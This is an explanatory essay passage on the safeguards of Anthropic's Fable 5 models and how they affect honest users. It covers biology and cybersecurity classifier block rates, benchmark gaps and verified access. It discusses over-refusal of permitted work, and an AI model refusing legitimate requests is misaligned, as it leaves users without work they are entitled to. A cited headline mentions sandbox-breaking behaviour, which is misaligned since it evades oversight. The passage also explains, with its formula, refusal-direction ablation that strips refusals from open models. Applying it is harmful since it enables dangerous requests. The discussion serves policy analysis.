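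Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filters are also broad because harmful and useful biology can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic blocks such dual-use requests, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary.

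In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork. Anthropic said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The filters have also become stricter at times. A US export-control order made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June. When it brought the model back, the company admitted that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

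Later versions reversed that. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let Fable look for software flaws, but not write programs to exploit them. The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure because some interventions are correct.

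In early testing of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The company measured the two reductions in cybersecurity blocks on different sets of products, so they may not combine. If both applied to the same kind of session, Fable 5.2 would block about 84% less than Fable 5 did just before the first reduction.

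### Whether honest users notice

The main reason to doubt that we can learn much about restricted AI models from the history of HTTPS is that encryption doesn't deprive honest users of anything. A visitor to an HTTPS site still gets the page they wanted, whereas a model that refuses a request withholds something the user asked for.

Anthropic's early data for Fable 5 show that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. This does not show that most people never run into the restriction, because one person can have many sessions. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, a person with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one.

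Blocks are probably concentrated among certain users, as Chrome's warnings about HTTP sites are, so a novelist may never see one while a virologist sees them throughout the day. This makes the reply more plausible for most users but less plausible for the rest. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the share of users in each occupation who encounter a block in a given month.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their benchmark scores gives another measure of what people lose to the restrictions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic thinks the interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. On a set of scientific tasks, the later versions scored 75.3% and 74.6%, a gap well within the margin of error that Anthropic gave for earlier tests on the same benchmark. The restrictions thus seem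 to lower scores by a few points at most, though benchmark tasks may involve security more often than ordinary programming does.

When a request is restricted, a Fable user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. That helps a student who asks how a virus spreads, but it helps a researcher much less if they chose Fable because the weaker model couldn't do the job.

The reply does not hold for security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Everyone can still use Claude to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or testing whether a flaw is exploitable, which are everyday tasks for defenders. Verified access is meant to prevent these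 refusals and interruptions, and the wait for Defense Access is short. Anthropic says that even approved users will have some requests blocked by mistake.

Model restrictions also differ from HTTPS in who benefits. HTTPS protects the visitor's own password and messages, while a model's refusal to write an exploit protects the people an attacker would have used the exploit against. An honest user who asked for the exploit doesn't benefit from the refusal and has good reason to look for another model, including some that no provider controls.

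### When anyone can download the weights

A hosted model runs on the company's computers, and users can only send it text and receive text back. To get past the classifier, they have to find text that it misclassifies, which is possible but difficult. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if its safeguards weren't there. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If someone finds a way through, the company can update the classifier for everyone and close the accounts of people who used the method.

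Default restrictions and verified access don't work once a developer publishes a model's weights. People who download the model run it on their own machines and can leave out any classifier, since it is a separate program. The developer can release a safer version later but can't recall the old one.

Refusals that a developer trained into the model do come with the download, but people can remove those too. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction r. They then removed that direction from each vector x:

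x′ = x − (r · x) r.

The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. Only one person needs the skill to alter a model this way, because that person can publish the altered model for others to download.

People who download the official version and change nothing still get a model that refuses dangerous requests, which may spare a curious teenager or a small business some harm. This default does little against attackers, who have a reason to look for the altered copy. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that the limits of Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models. The complaint is strongest where open models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones.

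A developer can make a published model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example from a web search. Filtering also keeps the knowledge from honest biologists, and a developer would have to train a second model to give it to verified ones.
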